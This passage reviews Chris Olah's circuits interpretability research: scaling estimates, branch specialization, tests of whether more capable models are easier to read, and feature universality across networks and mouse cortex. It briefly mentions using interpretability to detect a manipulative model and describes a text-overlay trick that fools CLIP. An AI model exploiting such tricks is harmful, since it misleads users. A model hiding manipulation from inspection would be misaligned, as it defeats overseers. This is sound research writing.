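Olah's next idea was to look for structure much larger than a circuit. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem does not need to analyze the foot carefully, researchers worried about manipulation might find the part of a model that handles social reasoning, study it closely and mostly ignore the rest. In another fictional example, Olah imagined that this part was only 0.1% of the model. Circuits would be a foundation for checking claims about larger structures, a bit like axioms in mathematics.

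The 2021 text also proposed "model diffing", named after the way programmers review only the changed lines of a program. If large models contain many of the same structures as small ones, researchers could compare a new model with one they already understood and analyze only the differences.

More people could also work on understanding larger models. Olah told 80,000 Hours that having 1,000 people systematically audit a high-stakes model did not seem "entirely crazy", given how many people already work on internet security. Circuits research was partly meant to show society that understanding networks is possible, so that the work would seem worth paying for.

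According to Hubinger, Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace pathways through complicated systems, and machine learning researchers without the computing power to train the largest models. But when Olah asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, almost all wanted it to give them steps for improving their models. In 2021 Olah said there were still no very compelling examples of that.

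Olah considered automation a real option but not a favorite, partly because Olah liked the idea of humans understanding things. Many proposals for automation also combined immature ideas about alignment with immature ideas about circuits, which gave them more ways to fail. Olah might become more excited about automation once those ideas were better developed, and meanwhile considered it "a good fallback".

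Olah was "relatively optimistic" about the method's prospects, and said this might mean a probability above 50%. Scaling still scared Olah most, and Olah admitted to being "probably slightly delusionally optimistic" as the person who ought to believe in the work most. In 2019 Olah had also written of being motivated more by aesthetics than by optimism. The forecast was therefore modest, and Olah's own caveats are probably reason to discount it a little further.

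Olah thought the work could be useful even if it succeeded only partly. Researchers might understand one slice of a powerful system well enough to tell whether the system was being manipulative, when nobody could understand the whole. Failing that, they might still catch some problems and get a second chance to build the system properly.

### Branch specialization

The group had some evidence of larger structures, most of it from networks with branches. A branch is a sequence of layers that has no access to what parallel layers are computing until their outputs are combined. InceptionV1 has nine blocks with four branches each. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that neurons with related functions tend to cluster in the same branch, and compared these clusters to brain regions.

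AlexNet was the earliest example they knew of. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches to train the network efficiently on two graphics processors. In the first layer, detectors of black-and-white edges and stripes formed in one branch and color detectors in the other, although nobody had designed the network to separate them.

InceptionV1 has clearer cases. Nine neurons in mixed3a distinguish black and white from color, and all nine are in the branch that looks at 5 by 5 patches. That branch has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons, or one eighth. If features landed in branches at random, the chance of this would be roughly

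$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^9 \approx \frac{1}{134{,}000{,}000}$$

In the next layer, mixed3b, all 30 curve-related features are in the 5 by 5 branch, which has one fifth of the neurons. If features were placed at random, the chance of that would be about (1/5)³⁰, or less than 1 in 10²⁰. The researchers presumably chose these categories after seeing the neurons, so such calculations overstate the evidence, but luck is still not a plausible explanation.

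A better alternative explanation is that larger patches suit certain features. Voss and colleagues replied that the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features, so if patch size alone were responsible, the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b should contain color detectors. They found neither. They guessed that a feedback loop during training was responsible. Once the early part of a branch contains some pieces of curves, the later part can easily build curve detectors from them, which makes it useful for the early part to form more of these pieces.

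To be useful for scaling, the structure should also exist in networks without explicit branches. The researchers looked at the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have none. To see which neurons connect strongly to which, they ignored the signs of the weights and used singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated color from black and white, as AlexNet's branches had. The second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that four branches might divide the neurons by level of detail as well as color. A small network they built with four branches seemed to do so.

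The same kinds of specialization reappeared when researchers retrained AlexNet, trained other split networks, or used photographs of places instead of ImageNet. But in AlexNet's later layers, they saw only dozens of small clusters and could not be confident that these were more than noise. Bozoukov (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find specialized branches in InceptionV1's later layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, and reported that similar features tend to be in branches with the same patch size.

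Branch specialization is good evidence that networks develop structure on a larger scale than circuits, but it falls far short of showing that 0.1% of a model does all the social reasoning. Color and curves are simple visual properties, and a branch that specializes in one can still share information with the other branches once they rejoin.

### How the arithmetic works out

A rough calculation shows how much these savings could achieve together. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters:

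$$\frac{175{,}000{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 3{,}500{,}000$$

So GPT-3 is as large as 3.5 million curve circuits. If motifs simplified the whole model 50-fold, 70,000 pieces would remain, or 70 for each of 1,000 people. The table uses either one week per piece, which is how long the group had expected the curve family to take, or three months, an assumed figure for the months it actually took.

| What 1,000 people have to explain | Pieces | Time at one week per piece | Time at three months per piece |
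|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 3,500,000 | 67 years | 875 years |
| The whole model, simplified 50-fold | 70,000 | 16 months | 17.5 years |
| Only 0.1% of the model | 3,500 | about a month | about a year |
| Only 0.1%, simplified 50-fold | 70 | one week | three months |

With both reductions, there would be fewer pieces than people, so most of the thousand people would not be needed. On these numbers, finding the right 0.1% cuts the work 1,000-fold, compared with 50-fold for the simplification, which partly justifies Olah's interest in large-scale structure.

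But the calculation is optimistic because it applies the factor of 50 to GPT-3 and not to the curve circuit. Equivariance had already reduced the curve circuit to about 1,000 numbers, and the researchers still needed months to explain it. If GPT-3 simplified by the same factor, it would have 3.5 billion numbers left to explain, which is still 3.5 million pieces of 1,000. To get down to 70,000 pieces of similar difficulty, GPT-3 would have to simplify by a factor 50 times larger than the curve circuit's.

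The calculation also assumes that a typical piece is no harder than the curve detectors. Christiano thought they might be among the easiest circuits, and that replacing even one random neuron in an image model could be much harder.

Researchers also assumed that they could study the pieces of a network separately. *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021), an outside review of the circuits program, describes this modularity as necessary for the approach. If every neuron responded equally to everything, or connected at random to all the others, researchers would not know where to begin. Trained networks seemed to be somewhat modular, but many small weights connect each circuit to neurons outside it. The review suggests deleting the neurons that supposedly explain a detector and measuring how much worse the detector gets.

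Neurons with several unrelated meanings are another problem. Olah gave the example of someone auditing a model for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the auditor has probably found bias. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is much less clear what to conclude. In 2021 Olah did not know whether the problem would go away in very large models, which have more neurons but also more things that would be useful to represent. Olah also worried that a feature could be spread so thinly over many neurons that a person looking at them one at a time would miss it. More auditors would not have solved the problem of these neurons, which *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later described as a roadblock for the original project.

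### Objections before 2022

In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan thought the strongest argument against this line of research was that it might not be tractable. The first circuits articles had appeared by then, and Filan wrote that they had involved manually inspecting all the weights and neurons, which Filan did not expect to scale. Filan also pointed out that a network could use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from its weights. People easily understand one another's concepts, but neuroscientists find it difficult to recover those concepts from the wiring of the brain.

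The comparison with neuroscience is uncomfortable because that field is far larger and has made only partial progress on the brain. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this was a real concern, but that people who study artificial networks have several large advantages. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists first that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like. They also have every connection and its exact weight, while neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect to which. Because an image network applies the same detector at every position, it may have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network.

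These advantages made circuit analysis possible, but they help less with the gap in size between InceptionV1 and GPT-3. Researchers already had complete access to both kinds of network, and a parameter count includes each shared weight only once, so weight reuse doesn't reduce GPT-3's 175 billion parameters any further.

*Transparency and AGI safety* raises the more practical difficulty that the usual first step, finding the images that most strongly activate each neuron, takes more computation as the network and the dataset grow. Researchers could instead see which groups of neurons respond to a given input, much as brain scans do, and study only those groups in detail. That would save effort but could overlook the small weights again. The review also objects that labels such as "car detector" are subjective, because a person chooses them after seeing a limited number of examples. This problem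 would presumably get worse with 1,000 people choosing labels.

Many people accepted the progress on vision models but thought other models would be different. Olah had heard this about models that are very large, work with language, plan, learn from rewards, or lack visual features, and called it "a pretty reasonable concern", though more reasonable for some than for others. But Olah remembered that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and believed nobody had expected this much progress. Critics who now demanded the same progress on language models risked changing the standard for success.

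This is a fair reason to distrust confident pessimism but a weaker one to expect success. The work since 2013 had included about three years of false starts, and by 2021 it covered 30% of the neurons in one network.

At the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah had recently begun to study language models. These contain ordinary layers of neurons but also attention heads, which move information between words and have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Olah expected to have to adapt the idea of a circuit to include them, but saw no fundamental reason why the approach should fail. The work was still "very preliminary", but Olah and colleagues had reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning (picking up a task from examples in the text), which had seemed quite easy. Olah thought models that plan by anticipating possible futures would be "very interestingly different"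 to study, though not necessarily harder.

A listener asked whether people could ever understand a system much smarter than they are. Olah answered that image classifiers are already better than most people at telling dog breeds apart, and that people can learn from them with some effort. Olah hoped that interpretability tools could make unfamiliar ideas understandable, much as microscopes and telescopes make visible what human eyes can't see. A system's concepts might become too alien beyond some level, but Olah thought that understanding systems up to and somewhat above human level would still be a big win for safety.

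Christiano was less worried about scale than Olah was. He thought researchers hardly ever understood any part of a network well, and should get much better at small parts before worrying about large models. If they succeeded, he saw a very good chance that they could eventually automate the literal steps a person takes to understand a network, efficiently enough for even the largest ones. Olah regarded this kind of automation as a fallback, but it was Christiano's main reason for optimism. It depends on people having steps that work, and in 2021 they had few examples beyond early vision.

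Christiano did not expect most neurons to have simple explanations. He thought many might be complicated messes of unfamiliar concepts, and that asking what one neuron means in a powerful system might make as little sense as asking what one transistor means in a computer. He admitted that the work on curve detectors had gone better than this view would have predicted. He was also somewhat skeptical of Olah's prediction that models would become easier to understand as they grew, though he acknowledged that Olah had far more experience. Christiano thought the most interpretable parts of models might get easier to understand with size while the least interpretable parts got harder, and he feared that the easy parts would lead researchers to move to larger models too early.

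## Do more capable models become easier to read?

Olah first drew his curve of how readable models are at different levels of capability for a talk in about 2017. The curve first peaks at models such as linear regressions, which are weighted sums of their inputs with coefficients that are easy to read. It then falls, rises to a second peak near human performance, and finally declines as the models' concepts become alien to humans.

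A hypothetical classifier in the valley, without the capacity for a proper dog detector, might rely on a mixture of brown fur, grass and red collars. When a commenter on Hubinger's post asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, belonged on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate, but hoped that people could still understand its concepts with effort. Hubinger suspected that the final drop in interpretability appears only because humans are doing the interpreting, and that a person with enough AI assistance might not see it.

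The post's only evidence was the comparison of InceptionV1 with AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has far fewer parameters, so the comparison is about capability, not size. Daniel Filan did not find this kind of evidence strong. Image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but he thought it was hard to reason confidently about such concepts without knowing how the network constructs them.

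### Readable features from varied training

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues suggested in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) that the variety of the training data affects how easy a model is to read. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to train a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random.

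The network had five convolutional layers, and the researchers found almost all of its readable features in the third, which locates objects such as coins and saws. The game randomizes the layout of objects but hardly varies its colors and rules, and the layers that seemed to deal with those were much harder to read. The researchers' "diversity hypothesis" is that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. With too little variety, a network can memorize shortcuts that need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

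To test this, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated how interpretable eight features of each network were, without seeing how many levels the network had trained on. The table shows the average of their four ratings for each number of levels.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
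|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other rated 9% interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was obvious. Hilton and colleagues still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

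They also tested their interpretation of the features by editing the weights. After they removed the saw feature, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to saws, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. But when they made the saws invisible instead, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways to detect saws.

These results support part of Olah's idea, since the networks that did better on new levels also had clearer features. But the researchers varied the training levels, not the size of the network, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the weaker networks were confusing.

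### Nine models and a two-choice test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the idea on people, using a task that Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron, and on the other side, nine that activate it least. In the middle are two new photographs, and the participant picks the one that activates the neuron more. The neuron's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

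The researchers compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1's other name) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They chose models that differed in several ways:

- ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 are deeper or wider convolutional networks.
- ViT-B is a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.
- Two CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million.
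- A "robust" ResNet-50 had gone through training that makes it harder to fool with slightly altered images.

The study covered 767 neurons in all, picked at random from many layers of each model, and about 30 paid online workers judged each one. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

When the reference images were photographs, people scored about 80% on every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. People did no better on any newer model than on GoogLeNet, and they did somewhat worse on ConvNeXt and the ViT. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate models were not easier to read. More training data did not help overall either, although in the two CLIP models people scored better on the later layers than on the early ones.

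People would score 80% if they knew the answer only 60% of the time and guessed the rest, because half their guesses would be right (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8).

The researchers had also made the task as easy as possible by using the photographs in all of ImageNet that activated each neuron most and least. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, they repeated the task with less extreme photographs, from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. Some decline is inevitable, because a selective detector responds weakly to almost everything and two weak responses are hard to tell apart. But a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of photographs do. People who had seen the images that activate a neuron most apparently knew rather little about the rest of its behavior.

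The study leaves much of Olah's idea untested. It scored single neurons, but Olah's curve was about concepts, which a network can also represent as directions across many neurons. Concepts could become crisper while neurons become more mixed. The study also did not test circuits, since a person can recognize what activates a neuron without knowing how the weights produce that response. All the models were small, too. GPT-3 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and the developers of the largest vision model of the time had not released its weights.

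People can also score above chance on this task with almost no information about what a neuron detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of each neuron's range. These images reveal almost nothing about what the neuron detects, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a ViT-B, presumably by ruling out the photograph that resembled the least activating images. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and this ViT 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and the ViT more than 26 points above its own.

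Nobody has reported such a baseline for GoogLeNet, so it is hard to be sure that the newest models are worse. It seems safer to conclude that they are not much better, because correcting for baselines of this size would change scores by only a few points.

### From 767 neurons to 70 million

People are too expensive for testing whole networks this way. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced them with a model that estimates how similar two images look to a person. For each of the two new photographs *q*, they computed its average similarity *s* to the strongly activating images *E*⁺ and subtracted its average similarity to the weakly activating ones *E*⁻:

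$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The probability of a correct choice then depends on how far the right photograph *q*⁺ is ahead of the wrong one *q*⁻:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two photographs fit equally well, *p* is 0.5. The constant α sets how quickly *p* moves away from 0.5, and the researchers fitted it to 5% of the human data. A neuron's score is its average *p* over 20 such tasks.

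The scores matched the human ones closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across neurons. Noise in the human answers limits the correlation across neurons to about 0.82. The scores also predicted how well people would do on untested neurons. The researchers picked neurons with very high or very low scores from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and 236 new participants did best on the high-scoring neurons and worst on the low-scoring ones.

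They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 vision models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest, which adds to the suspicion that the Distill group had chosen an unusually favorable network. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between models came from how hard their worst neurons were to read, since the best neurons were about equally readable in every model.

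The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its score jumped to around 0.93 after one pass through the data, then slowly declined while its accuracy kept rising. Olah's curve would suggest the opposite for a model still approaching human performance.

The automated score imitates the two-choice task, though, so it probably has the same flaw. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored well above 0.5, so a correct choice in this task must depend partly on something other than learned concepts.

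### Do feature visualizations help people?

Researchers also used the two-choice task to compare the optimized images of feature visualization with ordinary photographs. According to Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, Borowski and colleagues had found that optimized images helped people predict what activates a neuron in GoogLeNet, but no more than photographs that strongly activate it. The 2023 comparison extended this to other models. Optimized images worked better for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, but photographs were still far more helpful. In the harder version of the task, people with only optimized images did little better than chance. The researchers left vision transformers out of this part because there was no generally accepted way to make optimized images for them.

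Feature visualization may also transfer poorly because researchers had refined it mostly on GoogLeNet. On a network trained to play the game CoinRun, it produced only "featureless clouds of color" beyond the first layer, and nothing Hilton and colleagues tried improved the results. They thought the network recognized objects by small arrangements of pixels, a shortcut that works on images from the game but behaves unpredictably on the much wider range of images an optimizer can create. Examples from the game did reveal readable features.

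Optimized images can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that these images are not guaranteed to be reliable, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites that work as evidence that the method is easy to fool. It also cites two papers that found that explanations based only on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, including photographs, are easy to manipulate.

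A label based only on optimized images and the photographs that most activate a neuron may be right about what makes it fire hardest and still leave out much of what it does. This is a concern for the many InceptionV1 neurons that the Distill group studied only in this way, for a few minutes each. It matters little for the curve detectors, because the group also tested them on drawn curves, examined their weights and built a copy by hand.

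### Scoring directions instead of neurons

Colin and colleagues addressed the objection about single neurons by using sparse autoencoders to find directions. Directions found this way are often easier to read than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, a random sample of such directions was significantly more interpretable than a random sample of neurons.

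The new study covered six vision transformers. Two were trained on labeled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on very large collections of images, with or without captions. Participants saw images that explained a feature. Some then clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. The click score ran from 0 to 100, with chance at 50. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

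ViT-B, which was trained on labeled images, scored 86 on the clicking task, while the four foundation models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. The descriptions gave a similar result. Colin and colleagues concluded that interpretability does not correlate with capability, but they tested only six models, too few to establish this. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. These were not statistically significant, but if they held up in a larger sample, they would indicate that interpretability declines substantially as accuracy rises.

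Only one pair of models differed mainly in size. The larger, ViT-B, scored higher than ViT-S on clicks (86 against 80), and people agreed slightly more in how they described its features, although their descriptions didn't fit the images any better. This is very weak evidence for Olah's curve.

The best predictor of readability was how local a feature was, meaning how much its activity was confined to one small region of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was among the most readable of the foundation models. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them. This is a reason for caution about the original curve too, since it relied on researchers' impressions of which networks made sense.

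### Language models

Early evidence from language models also counted against the curve. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the labeling of neurons. They showed GPT-4 the pieces of text that most activated a neuron and had it write a short explanation. A model then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on other text, and they scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual firing.

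They did this for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that the technique did worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

That decline could mean that neurons in larger models are less readable, but it could also reflect the limits of the technique. Scores went up when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. A short sentence is also a poor way to describe a neuron that has several unrelated meanings or detects something people have no word for.

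Neel Nanda doubted that the curve's dip exists in language models. In an exchange quoted in the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Nanda said that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, the opposite of what Olah had found for images. The post replies that this might still fit the curve, because one-layer models could be on the first peak, with the simple models, and every current language model could still be in the valley.

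The reply may be right, but it makes the curve hard to test. If any confusing model can count as being in the valley, only a model far beyond human level could contradict the prediction. The author acknowledged that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects, so it is unclear where such a model belongs on the curve. One commenter guessed that text suits clean algorithms because it comes in discrete pieces, while image models need many parameters just to turn pixels into meaningful features. That would explain why tiny language networks are readable while tiny image networks are confusing.

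More recent measurements of much larger models suggest that the average hides two opposite trends. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They separated what they call Rosetta neurons, which have a close match in an independently trained model, from the rest. As models grew, the Rosetta neurons became more selective, while the others stayed mixed or became more so.

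The number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than the network, roughly as

$$R \propto N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where *N* is the total number of neurons. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the Rosetta neurons increase about tenfold over that range, so their share of the network falls to around a fifth of what it was.

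Dravid and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. They assume that a feature's importance falls as a power of its rank, so that the feature ranked *r* has importance *r*^(−β), with β above 1. Making a feature's neuron cleaner helps the network less when the neuron is already fairly clean. The best allocation then gives clean neurons to the most important features, whose number grows as *N*^(1/β), and leaves the rest mixed together. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β of about 1.7. The theory also predicts that features already on clean neurons become cleaner as the network grows.

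Their measures of selectivity are indirect. For the language models, the measure was how concentrated a neuron's output weights were on a few words. For the vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a neuron's top 20 images showed one coherent thing. But one Rosetta neuron in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript almost perfectly from code in several languages, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. A neuron outside the Rosetta group that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09.

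If these trends hold, more capable models will have more neurons that fit Olah's expectation, but those neurons will make up a smaller share of the network. This is close to what Christiano guessed in 2021.

Results are better for models designed to be readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models with an added module for human-understandable concepts. All four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved over a thousandfold range of training compute, and the module had only a small, fixed effect on how performance scaled. The researchers used trends from small models to predict the results of one with 8 billion parameters. These findings are encouraging for the design of readable models, but they do not show that ordinary training makes networks easier to read.

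### Olah's reassessment

In a reply to the forum post, Olah wrote that people shouldn't take the curve too seriously, because it had been a vague intuition even when he drew it and might not be true. He still thought that in some cases models become harder to understand and then easier, and he gave a longer series of examples. Among networks that read handwritten digits, one without hidden layers is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Larger convolutional networks for digits or small photographs are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah stressed that these were informal observations.

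The series ends with InceptionV1, where Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's comparison begins. Their results therefore contradict the guess that the rise Olah had seen would continue, but not the rise itself.

Olah listed several possible explanations for the rise and suspected a mixture of them:

- Weak models may be unable to express the true concepts, as he had originally proposed.
- Models trained on easy datasets may overfit, which means that they memorize peculiarities of the training examples. ImageNet is harder, so its models may overfit less. The CoinRun results fit this explanation best.
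- The clearer networks may, for some reason, have less superposition. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that wider layers tend to be more readable, as one would expect if features there have less need to share neurons.
- Overfitting may itself cause superposition, because memorized features respond to very specific cases and such rare features are easy to pack together.
- The pattern may be peculiar to vision models, or just to the ones he happened to study. GoogLeNet's first place among 835 models makes this quite plausible.

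Olah thought superposition was the main influence on how readable language models are. Their features typically fire much more rarely than those of vision models, so he expected the two cases to be quite different.

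## Do different networks learn the same features and circuits?

People who have explained one network can reuse that work on the next only if the two networks have parts in common. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed, as the third of their speculative claims, that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called this universality. If the strongest form of the claim were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up much of what a new model contains. If the claim were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

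The claim mattered a great deal for scaling. Months of work on one family of curve detectors are easier to justify if the same family appears in every vision model. Olah's idea of studying only the differences between a new model and a familiar one also depends on the two sharing most of their structure. But the group thought circuits research could continue without universality. They wrote that if every animal species had a completely unrelated anatomy, biologists might study only humans and a couple of domestic animals.

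### The evidence in 2020

Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets smooth, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers of different designs. They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on photographs of places, and repeatedly in simple networks trained from scratch. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put much work into comparing models. They suspected from it that universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits, was "likely true", but they did not know whether it held broadly or low-level visual features were an exception.

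Other researchers had already studied the question under the name "convergent learning", with mixed results. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found very low similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Li and colleagues had found that such networks learn some of the same small groups of directions, but not the same individual neurons. Others had connected the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple linear layer and lost little accuracy.

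Even a very high correlation between two neurons does not prove that they detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 100 dogs and 10 other furry animals. A neuron in one network fires for the 100 dogs, and a neuron in another fires for all 110 furry animals. The correlation between them is

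$$r = \frac{0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.11}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.11 \times 0.89}} \approx 0.95$$

A picture of a fur coat would activate only the second neuron, but this collection doesn't contain one. To tell the two neurons apart, researchers would need tests like those they had used on curve detectors, such as showing the neurons drawn images and inspecting their weights. To show that circuits are universal, they would also have to find matching features in several layers of many models and check that the same pattern of weights connects them.

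By 2021 Olah sounded more confident. He told 80,000 Hours that networks with different designs and training data were "literally learning the same weights", which he found even more remarkable than the shared features. The evidence from 2020 was too weak to establish this, although *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* later reported a similar curve circuit, which gives his claim some support.

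People often run together three findings that all go by the name of universality:

- Two networks have similar representations if they treat the same inputs as related to each other.
- They have the same feature if something in each network detects the same property of the input.
- They have the same circuit if they also compute that feature from earlier ones in the same way.

Similar representations are the easiest to measure, but shared circuits would save researchers the most work.

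### Familiar and unfamiliar features in CLIP

CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned to match images with their captions instead of sorting images into categories. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the group recognized many features in its early layers from other vision models. But the researchers also found neurons toward the end of the network that were far more abstract than any they had seen.

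They called these multimodal neurons because each responds to an idea in several forms. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Another fires for the color yellow and the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". A "morning" neuron responds to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes. Neuroscientists had found similar neurons in people about fifteen years earlier. The most famous responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

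These neurons affect how CLIP classifies images. One that responds to piggy banks also responds to the text "$$$", and the researchers used such text to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

CLIP is evidence for universality in early vision and against a single table of features that covers whole models. A complete catalog of InceptionV1's features would have missed most of what was new in CLIP's last layers, probably in large part because InceptionV1 had learned from category labels alone. A catalog of neurons would also have missed some of the information in CLIP. The model could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes even from a particular neighborhood, but the researchers never found a "San Francisco" neuron. They suspected that the information was in a direction across many neurons or in some more complex form.

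### A prediction about animal brains

Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if biologists found a previously unknown feature in animals after an artificial network had predicted it. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something close to this in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They recorded neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network much as the Distill group had used feature visualization. For each neuron, they made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, but that the network predicted would each activate the neuron at least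 85% as strongly as its single best image. When the same mice saw these images, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to the best image.

Many neurons divide their patch of the visual field into two parts. One requires a fixed pattern, and the other responds to almost any piece of a preferred texture. Covering the fixed part of a neuron's best image reduced its response to 74% of the original level, and covering the texture part reduced it to 33%. The texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part in about 77% of the 1,200 neurons analyzed, and coarser detail in about 5%.

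The researchers also took bird outlines from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different stripes. According to the predictive network, 39% of the neurons responded most to a boundary where only the fineness of the stripes changed, 22% to one where only their angle changed, and 38% to one where both changed.

Ding and colleagues wrote that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. This supports the 2020 suggestion well but doesn't cleanly confirm it. They had searched for any kind of invariance and drew the comparison afterward, and one of them, Sophia Sanborn, had discussed links to neuroscience with the Distill group by 2020. The mouse neurons also need a particular pattern in their fixed part, which is more specific than a preference for coarse texture. The results on stripes come from a convolutional network's predictions, so the network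 itself may have contributed to them. However, standard simulated cells put through the same test mostly preferred images without a boundary.

The experiments also do not establish that the mouse and InceptionV1 share a circuit. Ding and colleagues studied connections between mouse neurons, but they tested whether neurons that tolerate more variation receive input from neurons that tolerate less. They did not test whether the mouse combines fine-texture and coarse-texture inputs as InceptionV1 does.

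### Whether representations converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of convergence in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between vision and language models, and approach a shared statistical model of reality.

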